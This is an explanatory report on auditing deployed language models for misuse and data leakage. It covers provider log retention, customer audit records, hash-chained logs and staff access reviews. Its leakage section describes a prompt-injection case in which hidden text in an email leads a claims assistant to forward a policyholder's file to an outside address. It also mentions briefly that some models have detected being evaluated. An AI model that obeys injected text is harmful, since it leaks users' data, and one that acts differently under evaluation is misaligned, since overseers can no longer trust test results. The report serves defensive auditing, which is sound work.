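# Auditing Deployed Language Models for Misuse and Data Leakage

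## What an audit of a deployed language model examines

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to written input with text. It is deployed once a company puts it into public or commercial use. People outside the company then use it, other firms build products on it, and several companies' computers store records of what passes through it. An audit of a deployed model checks stated claims about it against stated criteria, using evidence that someone else could re-examine. This report covers the claims that people are not misusing the model, or that someone catches them when they do, and that neither the model nor the systems around it leak data.

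The provider is the company that runs the model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A customer is an organisation that uses the model under a contract or through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another). Customers often build their own products on the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on a provider's model, and a policyholder asks it about the status of a water damage claim. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical request into eight stages, and much of the work happens outside the model. The insurer's application receives the question (stage 1) and looks up which tools it has, such as a claims database and an email sender (2). It then sends the model a prompt that combines the question, the tool list and the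 insurer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt (3). The application may also add passages from a document store (retrieval-augmented generation) or notes from earlier conversations (memory) to this prompt. The model responds with a plan to query the database (4). The application runs the query (5), puts the result into a new prompt (6), gets the final answer from the model (7) and shows it to the policyholder (8). Stages 3 to 5 may repeat many times before the final answer. The model's context is all the text available to it when it writes a reply.

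The request also leaves copies behind. The insurer's application writes its own log and may cache answers for reuse. The provider usually keeps an abuse-monitoring log of prompts, outputs and automatic labels, which it uses to enforce its rules. If the customer has arranged for zero data retention, the provider instead keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, apart from listed exceptions.

Who controls each part depends on what the customer bought. Microsoft's rule is that whoever performs a task generally has the security duties that go with it. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), assigns responsibility for each part. With a finished product such as ChatGPT, the customer is responsible for what its people type, and the product's developer is responsible for the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool calls.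 A firm that runs a model on rented bare servers is responsible for all of these. The insurer uses a managed platform, which falls between these two cases. It is responsible for the users' input and the system prompt, the supplier of the agent software is responsible for the prompts that call tools, and responsibility for the retrieved documents is "shared". Sharing it is awkward because CoSAI's own principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, and because a good deal of private data enters the prompt through retrieved documents.

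CoSAI also works through a hypothetical leak, in which an attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform is responsible for keeping clients' processes separate. The application's developer should have built access controls to keep the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. An auditor investigating such a leak will therefore need records from several firms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that in practice developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information,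 and that privacy law or promises to business customers can stop them from sharing it.

### Misuse, and five ways for data to leak

Misuse is use of the model that breaks the provider's usage rules or the law. A fraudster who has the model write phishing emails misuses it, and so does a thief who sends requests with a stolen API key, even if the requests are ordinary. Data leakage is the disclosure of data to someone not entitled to it, whether through the model, the application around it or the stored records. One event can be both, as when an outsider gets the claims assistant to reveal a policyholder's file, but a leak can also happen without misuse.

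One kind of data leak begins in training, when a model memorises some of its training text closely enough that a person can later recover it, or at least detect that it was there. Document permissions do not prevent this, since the text is stored in the model itself. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an attacker who feeds a medical assistant a rare patient record and finds that the model predicts it with almost complete confidence. They conclude that the record was most likely in the training data. The model's confidence is some evidence of this, but a record in a standard format may be easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it.

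Other leaks come through the context. In another invented case from Zhang and colleagues, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and gets material from a restricted file on salaries, because the retrieval step did not check whether the developer had permission to see it. A badly built cache can mix up users in a similar way. If the application looks up saved answers by the question's wording alone, the second person to ask for "my recent project status" receives the first person's. Failing to clear memory between sessions has the same effect. In all of these cases, the error is in the application, which gives the model text it should never have received.

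A model can leak data through a tool without including any of it in its answer. Suppose the claims assistant reads incoming email and can send replies, and one message contains hidden text telling it to forward the claim file to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it has been subject to prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source overrides the model's intended instructions. The policyholder may still see a normal reply. An auditor who reads only the conversation will miss the leak, so it matters that CoSAI wants agent software to record every tool call and its parameters.

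Stored records can leak without the model being involved. Zhang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while the logging system writes the traveller's card number and security code in plain text. If anyone on the internet can open the database holding that log, the fault is exposed storage. If the database is properly locked but an employee with a valid login looks up a traveller out of curiosity, the fault is improper reading by staff. Zhang and colleagues put both under "secondary leakage", but an auditor has to look for them differently. A scan from outside can find an open database. The system's access controls permit the employee's login, so only an access review will catch the misuse. This is a periodic check of who can read stored data, who did read it, and whether each reading was justified.

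### How an audit differs from testing and monitoring

Developers' tests before release are useful, but they run under conditions the developers set. Rao and colleagues list reasons why the results may not carry over to real use: the same input can produce different outputs, real users and connected systems vary far more than test conditions can, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Tests before release also cannot cover a document store that the insurer connects six months later.

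Monitoring starts once the system is at least partly in operation. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any kind of measurement during that period, possibly continuous. For example, a provider that scans live conversations for signs of fraud is monitoring, even if it has made no claims to anyone and nobody outside ever sees the results.

An audit checks a claim, and may use test results and monitoring records to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The paper recommends that audits of leading developers cover risks including intentional misuse and the theft of user data.

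Some writers use "audit" more broadly. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviews ten company "self-audits" of language models, meaning evaluations that a company runs as part of a release. This report classes those as tests before release. The paper is about social bias, but one finding also matters for leakage: 17 of the 23 evaluations assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a bad answer or started from openly harmful material. The junior developer who received the salary file was not hostile, so a test built around attackers could easily have missed the fault.

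An audit needs a claim precise enough to be false, such as "Our staff read customers' conversations only for a recorded reason" rather than "We take privacy seriously." It also needs a criterion, such as the provider's rule that every reading must carry a case number that a second employee approved beforehand, and evidence, in this case the access records and case files. The auditor needs some independence, since the employee who approves the readings is a poor judge of whether the approvals were sound. However, more independent auditors tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's own statements may rest on substantial inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a party with no stake in the answer, while outsiders often cannot see enough to judge. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information under secure conditions.

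Their proposal does not cover companies that only deploy someone else's model, so the insurer's document permissions would need a separate audit. They hold that such an audit is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. They also warn that changes in models, software and user behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

### A control on paper and a control in use

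A control is a measure meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing public companies' controls over their financial reporting, distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is effective in design if it would meet its objective when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it works as designed and the people operating it have that competence and authority.

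A safeguard can be well designed and still fail in operation, so an audit examines both. For example, if a provider promises to delete conversation logs after 30 days, an auditor judges the design by checking that the nightly deletion job covers every place where logs end up, including backups. To judge the operation, the auditor checks whether the job ran every night of the year or failed for three weeks in March without anybody noticing.

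To test the design of a control, the standard recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final books, using the same documents and systems as the staff. For a language model, the auditor would send one request through the eight stages and look for every copy it leaves. To test whether a control operates effectively, the auditor can, in increasing order of the evidence ordinarily provided, ask staff, watch them work, inspect documents, or carry out the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence than testing over a shorter one, and the two types of SOC report that service companies commission reflect this. *What is SOC 1?* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) describes Type 1 as covering design at one point in time and Type 2 as covering design and operation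 over a period, typically six to twelve months.

PCAOB adds that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

### Two pieces of arithmetic

Providers look for misuse largely with classifiers, which are models that label a message, conversation or account, for example as likely fraud. A classifier's true positive rate is the share of actual misuse it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Even when both rates are excellent, most flagged cases can be harmless, because harmless cases are far more common than misuse.

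If 100 of a million conversations are misuse, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 of the other 999,900 conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is misuse. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about 1,000, so about one in twelve flagged conversations is misuse. To interpret either rate, an auditor therefore needs the other rate and some idea of how common misuse is. The auditor also cannot work out the true positive rate by reading only the flagged conversations, because the ten missed cases are among the roughly 990,000 that the classifier did not flag.

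The other calculation gives an upper bound on the share of bad records when a sample contains none. Auditors rarely read every record. *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, explains that auditors draw random samples from across the period for a Type 2 report. Let p be the true share of bad records. The chance that n random draws contain none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher p would make a clean sample even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so. If a sample of 60 records contains no bad ones, the bound is about 5%, and for a clean sample of 300 it is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the same rule to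 surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

If a provider's staff opened 40,000 conversations last year and an auditor finds a good reason for all 300 in a random sample, the result is still compatible with a 1% rate of unjustified readings, or about 400. If there was exactly one unjustified reading, the auditor would have to check 38,000 of the 40,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling is useful for estimating how often something happens, but a search of the whole log is better for learning whether it ever happened.

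The bound also holds only for the population that the auditor sampled. A sample of logged readings from January to June provides no evidence about July, or about an engineer who copied the database by an unlogged route. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record. If the auditor can spot only half of them, the bound doubles, to about 2% when the auditor finds none in a sample of 300.

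### Kinds of evidence

CoSAI sorts evidence into governance documents, technical descriptions, operational records, assessments and third-party attestations. For audits of misuse and leakage, it helps to divide these categories further by what an auditor can learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, contracts and system settings | Provider and customer | Would the control work if people followed it? |
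| Logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls | Provider and customer, each for its own part | What happened in a given request, and what data went out through a tool? |
| Access records and access reviews | Whoever stores the data | Who could read stored conversations, who did, and for what reason? |
| Classifier results on live traffic | Mostly the provider | Which conversations or accounts look like misuse? |
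| Results of monitoring that keeps content from staff | Provider or customer | Which signs of misuse can software pick up when no employee may read the text? |
| Leak tests on the model | Provider and outside researchers | Can a tester recover training text, or detect that it was there? |
| Leak tests on the application | Customer and the testers it hires | Can one user reach another's data, or can planted text make a tool send data out? |
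| Incident reports | Providers, customers, regulators and the press | Which failures came to light, and how did someone notice them? |

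## What is logged, where and for how long

Suppose a policyholder complains that an insurer's claims assistant showed her a stranger's address. An investigator needs a record of that conversation. There may be several records, one or none, depending on which firms stored the text, which features the application used and how long she waited to complain.

### The provider's copies

OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs and application state from its API. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state is data that a feature has to store to work, such as a conversation the user will return to or a file the model will search.

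How much application state OpenAI stores depends on the endpoint, the address within the API that a program calls. If the insurer's application calls the Chat Completions endpoint, the text goes into the abuse-monitoring log and OpenAI stores almost no application state (one exception is an encrypted cache that lasts up to 24 hours). With the Responses endpoint, OpenAI by default also stores the response for at least 30 days. With the Conversations endpoint, both the abuse-monitoring data and the application state stay until the customer deletes them. Application state from uploaded files and document stores also stays until the customer deletes it. Two teams at the insurer could therefore both use OpenAI's API on its default settings, with one leaving text there for a month and the other for years. To check a claim such as "OpenAI deletes our policyholders' questions after 30 days", an auditor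 has to look at which endpoints the code calls.

Sending data to outside tools creates further copies. Many applications reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. If the assistant sends an address over MCP to another firm's repair-cost estimator, that firm's retention rules apply to that copy, not OpenAI's 30-day period.

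Anthropic's default for API traffic is close to OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. But if its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If Anthropic keeps both for the maximum time, then for five years after it deletes the text, an auditor could count the flags but not read the conversations to check whether the flags were right.

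Individual features have their own retention periods. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists 29 days for requests sent in batches, while uploaded files and the transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts stay until the customer deletes them. In Claude Enterprise, a chat product for companies, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period.

Google's logging rules differ by service. Google keeps prompts, added context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days under its *Additional usage policies*. For most Gemini models on Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, it logs prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. By default, it exempts customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging. For other companies' models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and GPT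 Astra, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

| Service | Routine copy of prompts and outputs | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most endpoints | Until deleted, for stored conversations, files and document stores |
| Anthropic API | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text, up to 7 years for classifier scores; until deleted for files and hosted agents |
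| Claude Enterprise | Indefinite unless the customer sets a period | Up to 2 years for flagged text, even past the customer's own period |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Until deleted or expired, for uploaded files |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | None | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | |

Contracts, court orders and legal duties can change these defaults. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* made a 30-day copy compulsory for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers who had arranged for zero data retention. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers have been able to keep that copy on their own servers since November.

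### The customer's records

A provider sees requests coming from the insurer's account. Only the insurer, as the provider's customer, knows which policyholder typed the question and what the application did between calls to the model, so most leak investigations have to start with the customer's records.

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot, its AI assistant, are unusually detailed. Purview, the company's compliance software, writes one automatically when an employee uses Copilot, provided that the organisation has auditing turned on. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record identifies the user, the time, the application, the model and its version, and the version of any agent involved. It lists every file, email or site that Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label, the action (such as reading or changing it) and whether the action succeeded. It also flags any detected jailbreak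 attempt (a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards) and any document in which a prompt injection was detected.

The record lists ID numbers for the prompt and the response but doesn't include their text. To read the text, an investigator needs eDiscovery, a separate set of tools for collecting documents for legal or internal inquiries. Microsoft also warns that the record doesn't identify the device. An auditor can learn from the Purview record that Copilot opened the salary file for a junior developer, but not whether the answer included any salaries.

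OpenAI offers customers two kinds of log. The audit log for its API platform records administrative actions, such as creating keys, adding users and changing projects. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, an account owner must switch it on, and can then switch it off only through OpenAI's support staff. A customer that never switched it on may have no record of who created which key. The other log is part of the Compliance Platform, which OpenAI provides to organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. The platform supplies a running log of workspace events and a separate interface for looking up the workspace's current state.

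That log goes back only 30 days, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who want more to download it continuously. Purview keeps Copilot records for 180 days by default, according to Microsoft. Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed in its own Compliance API for six years, and keeps chats and files for as long as the customer has chosen. An auditor who tests a control over twelve months needs records from all twelve, so a customer that starts downloading OpenAI's log only when the auditor arrives will be missing eleven months of records.

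Customers who write their own applications decide what to log, and the hardest choice is whether to include the text. *LLM logging*, the software company GitLab's guidance for its own developers, forbids logging user inputs or complete prompts containing user data unless someone has explicitly permitted it. When the switch that implements this rule is off, the software still logs the event but drops the optional fields, including the prompt. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from running software, has conventions for generative AI that also leave out message text unless the developer opts in. They give common names to fields such as the requested model, the model that answered and the tool it called, so that logs from different suppliers can be combined.

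Other suppliers record the text by default. The automation company UiPath logs what one of its products sends to a language model and what comes back. Entries stay visible for 60 days, according to UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions*, and administrators can turn off the saving of text or mask personal data before it reaches the model. Google now gives developers a log of their own Gemini API requests and responses, separate from its abuse-monitoring log. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is on by default for one type of call, and for a second type in projects created since 26 October 2026. Entries are kept for 55 days unless the developer picks a shorter period, but those the developer copies into a dataset have no time limit. A firm could therefore be storing its users' conversations without anyone there having decided to do so.

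### Rebuilding a suspected leak

The policyholder who saw the stranger's address used the assistant on 12 October and complained on 20 November, 39 days later. If the insurer's application used OpenAI's or Anthropic's API with the ordinary 30-day retention period, the provider had deleted its routine copy by then. The table uses invented entries to show what a useful record kept by the insurer would contain.

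| Field | Entry | What the investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Policyholder 5512, signed in on the website | Find the conversation or establish who received the data |
| Time | 12 October, 14:02:11 | Match the entry to records at other firms |
| Model version | A dated release | Repeat the request on the same model |
| System prompt version | 38, in use since 11 October | Find other conversations under the same instructions |
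| Retrieved documents | Claim file 2071, which belongs to policyholder 8830 | Tell where the address came from |
| Tool calls | Claims database, searched by street name; no email sent | Check whether data also went elsewhere |
| Classifier result | Personal-data scanner found an address | Tell whether the scanner missed the problem |
| Action taken | Reply shown unchanged | Tell whether anything happened after the scanner's warning |

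The investigator finds the conversation by identity and time and sees that the application retrieved file 2071, which belongs to someone else. The tool call shows that the model searched the database by street name, and the two policyholders live on the same street. Version 37 of the system prompt included an instruction to ask for a claim number first, but version 38 did not. The more fundamental fault is that the database returned another person's file, since a system prompt cannot replace a permission check. The scanner flagged the address, but the application had no rule for acting on the warning.

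The investigator can then look for other victims. Suppose the assistant had 1,900 conversations under version 38. A search for log entries where the file's owner differs from the signed-in policyholder takes minutes and finds 14.

Without the retrieved-documents field, the complaint still shows that the assistant gave out a stranger's address, but not where the address came from. It could have come from the database, a cached answer, memory left over from another session or the model's training data, or the model could have made up an address that happened to exist. Each of these has a different remedy. To find the other 14 cases, the investigator would have to read 1,900 conversations, if the insurer kept their text, and recognise which ones contained a stranger's details.

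### Altered entries and missing entries

Someone who caused a leak may want to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes that detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, in such a way that the same text always gives the same code, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. In a chain, each entry's code is computed from the entry together with the code before it. With H for the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for three entries, the codes are h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃). Here are three entries from the insurer's log with made-up codes, much shorter than real ones:

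| Entry | Text | What goes into the hash | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11, policyholder 5512 asks about a claim | Entry 1 | 4c1a |
| 2 | 14:02:12, application retrieves file 2071 | 4c1a and entry 2 | 90fe |
| 3 | 14:02:15, application shows the reply | 90fe and entry 3 | b733 |

If an employee changes "2071" to the policyholder's own file number, entry 2 no longer produces 90fe, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. An employee who can write to the whole log could easily hide the change by recomputing the codes for entries 2 and 3. The insurer therefore needs to give the latest code, b733, to someone the employee doesn't control, such as the auditor. The forged chain will end in a different code. Checking the log against b733 also reveals whether entries were deleted from the end, since the chain would otherwise still be valid without entry 3.

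The chain cannot reveal that an event was never logged or that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the application had failed to record the retrieval, the log would contain only the question and the reply, correctly chained, and the code held by the auditor would still match. OpenAI calls the events in its compliance log "immutable, append-only", meaning that they can't be altered once logged, but this doesn't establish that every event was logged.

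In February 2026, OpenAI began restoring entries missing from customers' audit logs, including those that recorded when API keys were created or deleted and when users were added. It rebuilt what it could from other data, but it couldn't recover some details because it no longer had the underlying records.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes events missing from the logs of Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Knowles, who works at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, created a test agent, performed administrative actions that Microsoft had listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four types of event were missing, including changes to an agent's sign-in and logging settings. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by October 2025, but in later tests two of the four types were logged only some of the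 time. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce this.

Any auditor can use the same method of causing a known event and then looking for its entry in the log. Auditors can also compare independent counts. If the insurer's log shows 48,200 calls to the model in a month and the provider billed for 50,000, then 1,800 calls need an explanation. The cause might be automatic retries, a part of the application that does not log its calls, or a stranger using the insurer's key.

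### What to collect for each kind of threat

The eight fields above are enough for a simple leak, but Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging much more. They sort threats to applications built on language models into 14 categories and identify which records would reveal an attack or a fault in each.

For retrieval, they would log the user, query, document and access decision together, so that software can compare every retrieval with the user's permissions. They would also watch for users who send unusually broad queries to pull in as many documents as possible. For answers, they would log what a personal-data scanner found and whether the application redacted it. An application should treat any sensitive finding left unredacted as a high-priority incident, which the insurer's application failed to do on 12 October.

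Faults in memory and caches need other records. Zhang and colleagues propose logging every change to the assistant's memory with its author, and attaching to each answer the IDs of the memory entries used to produce it. For caches, the application should compare the requester's identity with the one stored with the saved answer and flag any mismatch. They also suggest planting canaries (made-up strings that should never appear elsewhere) in one customer's context and scanning other customers' answers for them. Finding a canary is strong evidence of a leak, but finding none is only weak evidence that there is no leak, since the fault may affect only some servers or kinds of request.

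For prompt injection, the proposed logs would record where each retrieved passage came from and a hash of its text, so that an investigator can tell whether someone has since changed the document. They would also flag tool results that contain commands where the application expected data. Signs that someone is trying to extract training text include long runs of nearly identical prompts, requests for the model's word-by-word probabilities, and usage that repeatedly stops just short of a limit.

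Some of these records are much stronger evidence than others. A mismatch between a file's owner and its reader is close to proof of a fault. Attackers send long runs of nearly identical prompts, but so do developers testing a product. Because developers are far more common than attackers, most alarms triggered by these runs will probably be false.

Some of the proposals create the risk they are meant to control. To measure how well redaction works, Zhang and colleagues would compare the model's raw answer with the cleaned version that the user saw. An application that stores both keeps the data that redaction was supposed to remove. Making the comparison immediately and storing only the result would be safer. Hashing protects long passages better than short, predictable data. Any one bank has few enough possible card numbers that a computer can hash them all and look for a match, unless the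 hash also uses a secret key.

### Where the records run out

Shared API keys make the identity field less useful. In OpenAI's audit record, the actor behind an event is listed as either a signed-in session or an API key. If ten developers share one key, the actor could be any of them, or anyone who has stolen the key. The record can include an IP address, which may narrow the list, but not if all ten work through the same office network. The usual remedy is a separate key for each person or program.

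Employees also use AI tools that their employer has not approved. Purview can record some of this use by inspecting network or browser traffic, but Microsoft charges by volume for records of other companies' AI applications, and an organisation gets none until it turns on that billing. If an employee photographs a claim file with a private phone and uploads it to a personal chatbot account, the employer's logs do not record it. The chatbot's provider has a record, but the employer does not know which name or account to ask about.

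If an organisation runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own servers, no provider keeps an abuse-monitoring log. For the insurer, this would mean one fewer outside copy of its policyholders' data, but the auditor would have no independent count of requests to compare with the insurer's own. A fraudster who runs such a model at home can record nothing, so audits of deployed models miss this kind of misuse.

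Deleting a chat has different effects on personal and work accounts. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat deleted from a personal Claude account disappears from the history at once and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. For Copilot, an employer can set a retention period. If an employee deletes a chat before that period ends, Microsoft moves the messages to a holding folder and permanently deletes them only after it ends. The Purview record may then outlast the text, leaving the investigator with the ID of a message that no longer exists.

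Finally, a log detailed enough to explain a leak is also worth stealing, and if exposed it can reveal far more than the assistant did. One compromise is to store identifiers and text separately, restrict access to the text more tightly, and delete it sooner. The insurer could keep the eight fields for thirteen months, enough to cover a full audit year, and the conversations for 90 days. If a complaint arrived on day 91, the investigator could still see which file the application had retrieved, but not what the assistant had told the policyholder.

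## Who can read stored conversations, and how that access is checked

Safety reviewers, engineers fixing faults, support staff and outside contractors may be able to open a provider's stored conversations. Programs such as backup jobs can open them too, using their own logins, called service accounts. An access review checks which people and programs have this access and how they have used it.

### An access review, step by step

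Suppose a provider's policy allows staff to read a conversation only after an automated flag or a customer's written request. The auditor first lists every person and service account able to read conversations. This list should come from the systems that grant access, because managers forget people. It should include administrators who could give themselves permission and anyone who knows a service account's password, since an engineer who logs in as the backup job, for example, can read whatever that job can.

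Someone other than the account's holder checks whether each account that can read stored conversations still needs that access. Suppose there are 46 accounts held by people and 11 service accounts. Personnel records show that two reviewers moved to sales in March, and one service account belongs to a search tool the provider has scrapped. The provider closes all three accounts, but the auditor still has to find out whether anyone used them after they should have been closed.

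The third step is to sample the times someone read a stored conversation. The log lists 2,400 for the half-year, and the auditor picks 60 at random. To check that the log is working, the auditor also has a reviewer open a made-up conversation, then looks for the entry in the log.

The auditor then matches each reading to a flag, a support ticket or a customer's request. A case number in the log is not enough. The flag has to concern the conversation that the reviewer opened, and it has to be older than the reading. The reviewer also has to have been on the approved list that day. The matching might come out like this:

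| What the auditor finds | Readings |
|---|---|
| A flag on that conversation, raised before the reading | 55 |
| A customer's written request, dated before the reading | 3 |
| A case number that does not exist | 1 |
| A flag apparently raised 20 minutes after the reading | 1 |

Last, the auditor follows up the two exceptions. The reviewer swapped two digits in the missing case number, and the correct case exists. The other flag looked late because the ticket system recorded when it opened the ticket, but the classifier's own log shows the flag an hour before the reading. If the reviewer had instead created the flag afterward to justify reading the conversation out of curiosity, that would be a real breach, and the auditor would check that reviewer's other readings.

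All 60 readings turn out to be justified. By the 95% bound given earlier, up to about 117 of the 2,400 readings could still be unjustified. If an employee had looked up an ex-partner's conversations ten times in that half-year, a random sample of 60 would have a 78% chance of missing all ten readings.

Flags and readings are both database records, so software can check all 2,400 readings and list every one that has no earlier flag or request. That would probably find the ex-partner's conversations at once. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether a reviewer opened more of an account's history than they needed to investigate the flag.

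Neither method catches a reviewer who has a valid reason to open a conversation but later misuses what they read. A reviewer who properly opens a flagged conversation about a company takeover can buy shares that evening, and the access log will show only a permitted access.

### Anthropic's rules and their changing wording

Anthropic keeps a compulsory 30-day copy of traffic from its most capable models, the Mythos class, to look for misuse spread over many requests. Its rules on who may read the copy are unusually specific, and they have changed since Anthropic set them out on a help page in June 2026. By July, it had reworded the page and retitled it *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, where "covered models" means the Mythos class and any later models with similar capabilities.

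| | June 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff may read | After a flag for "potential serious harm" or on a customer's written request | Through "a controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm | As in July |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reasons to keep data past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty | As in July |
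| Technical white paper | Linked | Linked | Not linked |

All three versions include a promise that only "a small set of approved reviewers" can read the conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records every time someone reads one. Anthropic says reviewers cannot suppress or modify this log, but the promise does not mention the engineers who run the logging system. An auditor would want to know whether any of those engineers can also read conversations.

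The changes in wording can determine whether reading or keeping a conversation counts as a breach. Suppose an engineer opened an unflagged conversation to trace a fault, with a manager's approval but no request from the customer. The June rules forbid this. The July rules give a flag as only one example of a permitted route to access, so the auditor cannot tell whether the engineer broke them without Anthropic's internal list of routes. Or suppose a classifier flagged a conversation, nobody opened an investigation, and Anthropic still has the text on day 45. Anthropic should have deleted the text under the June rules, but may keep it under the July rules for up to two years, its limit for flagged content.

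An auditor therefore has to save a copy of each version of the rules and judge each reading of a conversation by the version in force that day. Otherwise a provider could pass an audit of last summer's readings under rules it wrote in the autumn. Even knowing the date may not settle which criterion applies. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated on 9 November, still gives a safety investigation, not a flag, as the reason for keeping data longer.

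Anthropic may still block export as it did in June, but the current page no longer includes that promise. An auditor who wants to test the block therefore needs to find the promise in a contract or an internal policy. The block is worth testing because it limits how much a dishonest reviewer can take, although a reviewer could still photograph the screen.

The auditor also needs the white paper, in the edition that applied during the audit period. The June page referred readers to it for the privacy controls and the threat model, meaning the attacks and abuses those controls are meant to withstand. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also reports a promise to use the retained data only for safety. Access records alone cannot confirm that the promise was kept, because they show that a conversation was opened but not what the reader did with it afterwards.

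In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, the lawyer Lutkus (2026) noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access, and asked whether the company had tracked such access before. Anyone auditing a period before June 2026 needs the answer, because an auditor can only sample access that was logged.

### Access records that customers can see

Anthropic offers some customers a record of staff access to their messages. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each time an employee views a covered message, an entry appears in the customer's activity feed within two business days. The entry gives the time, the employee's department, a reason code and the message's ID, but not the employee's name.

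Suppose the insurer's claims handlers use an internal tool built on Claude, and an entry arrives with the code for a safety review. If the tool saved the message ID that Anthropic returns with every answer, the insurer can find out which handler's request the reviewer read and ask Anthropic about it. But the entry does not identify the flag that led to the reading, so the insurer cannot do the matching step of an access review by itself.

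Only two codes apply to viewing, one for safety and usage-policy investigations and the other for incidents affecting the customer. Neither clearly covers viewing at the customer's request, which the June help page allowed. An auditor would have to ask which code Anthropic uses for it.

In June, Anthropic wrote in this documentation that it would preserve content beyond the normal period only after a person had reviewed it. By November, an automated system could also start the preservation, which still creates an entry for the customer. An entry's creation time also changed from when the customer could first see the entry to when Anthropic recorded it, and the entry may appear up to two business days after that. If the insurer's software fetches only entries created since its last check, it can miss those that appear late, so Anthropic advises overlapping the checks by two business days.

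Anthropic writes that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed the customer's content. This can be true only of the products covered, and the record leaves out Claude Enterprise chat, uploaded files, batches of requests, and Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. Customers must apply for the record, and platforms that serve Claude to their own end users can't get it, so the insurer would have to ask whether its policyholder assistant counts as such a platform. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the record covers messages written before the customer switched it on.

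Anthropic is also testing a signed log that, like a hash chain, lets customers detect later changes to these entries. Customers can verify that a particular entry is in the log and that today's log only adds to yesterday's. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes these as two of the checks people usually mean by verifying such a log. Customers still depend on Anthropic to have built the recording into every internal tool that can open their messages, so that every reading produces an entry.

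A customer can test one access route by asking Anthropic in writing to look at a particular message, then checking that an entry for that access appears within two business days. If it doesn't, something is wrong. The test covers only that route, so a customer who sees the entry still knows nothing about access by an engineer using another tool.

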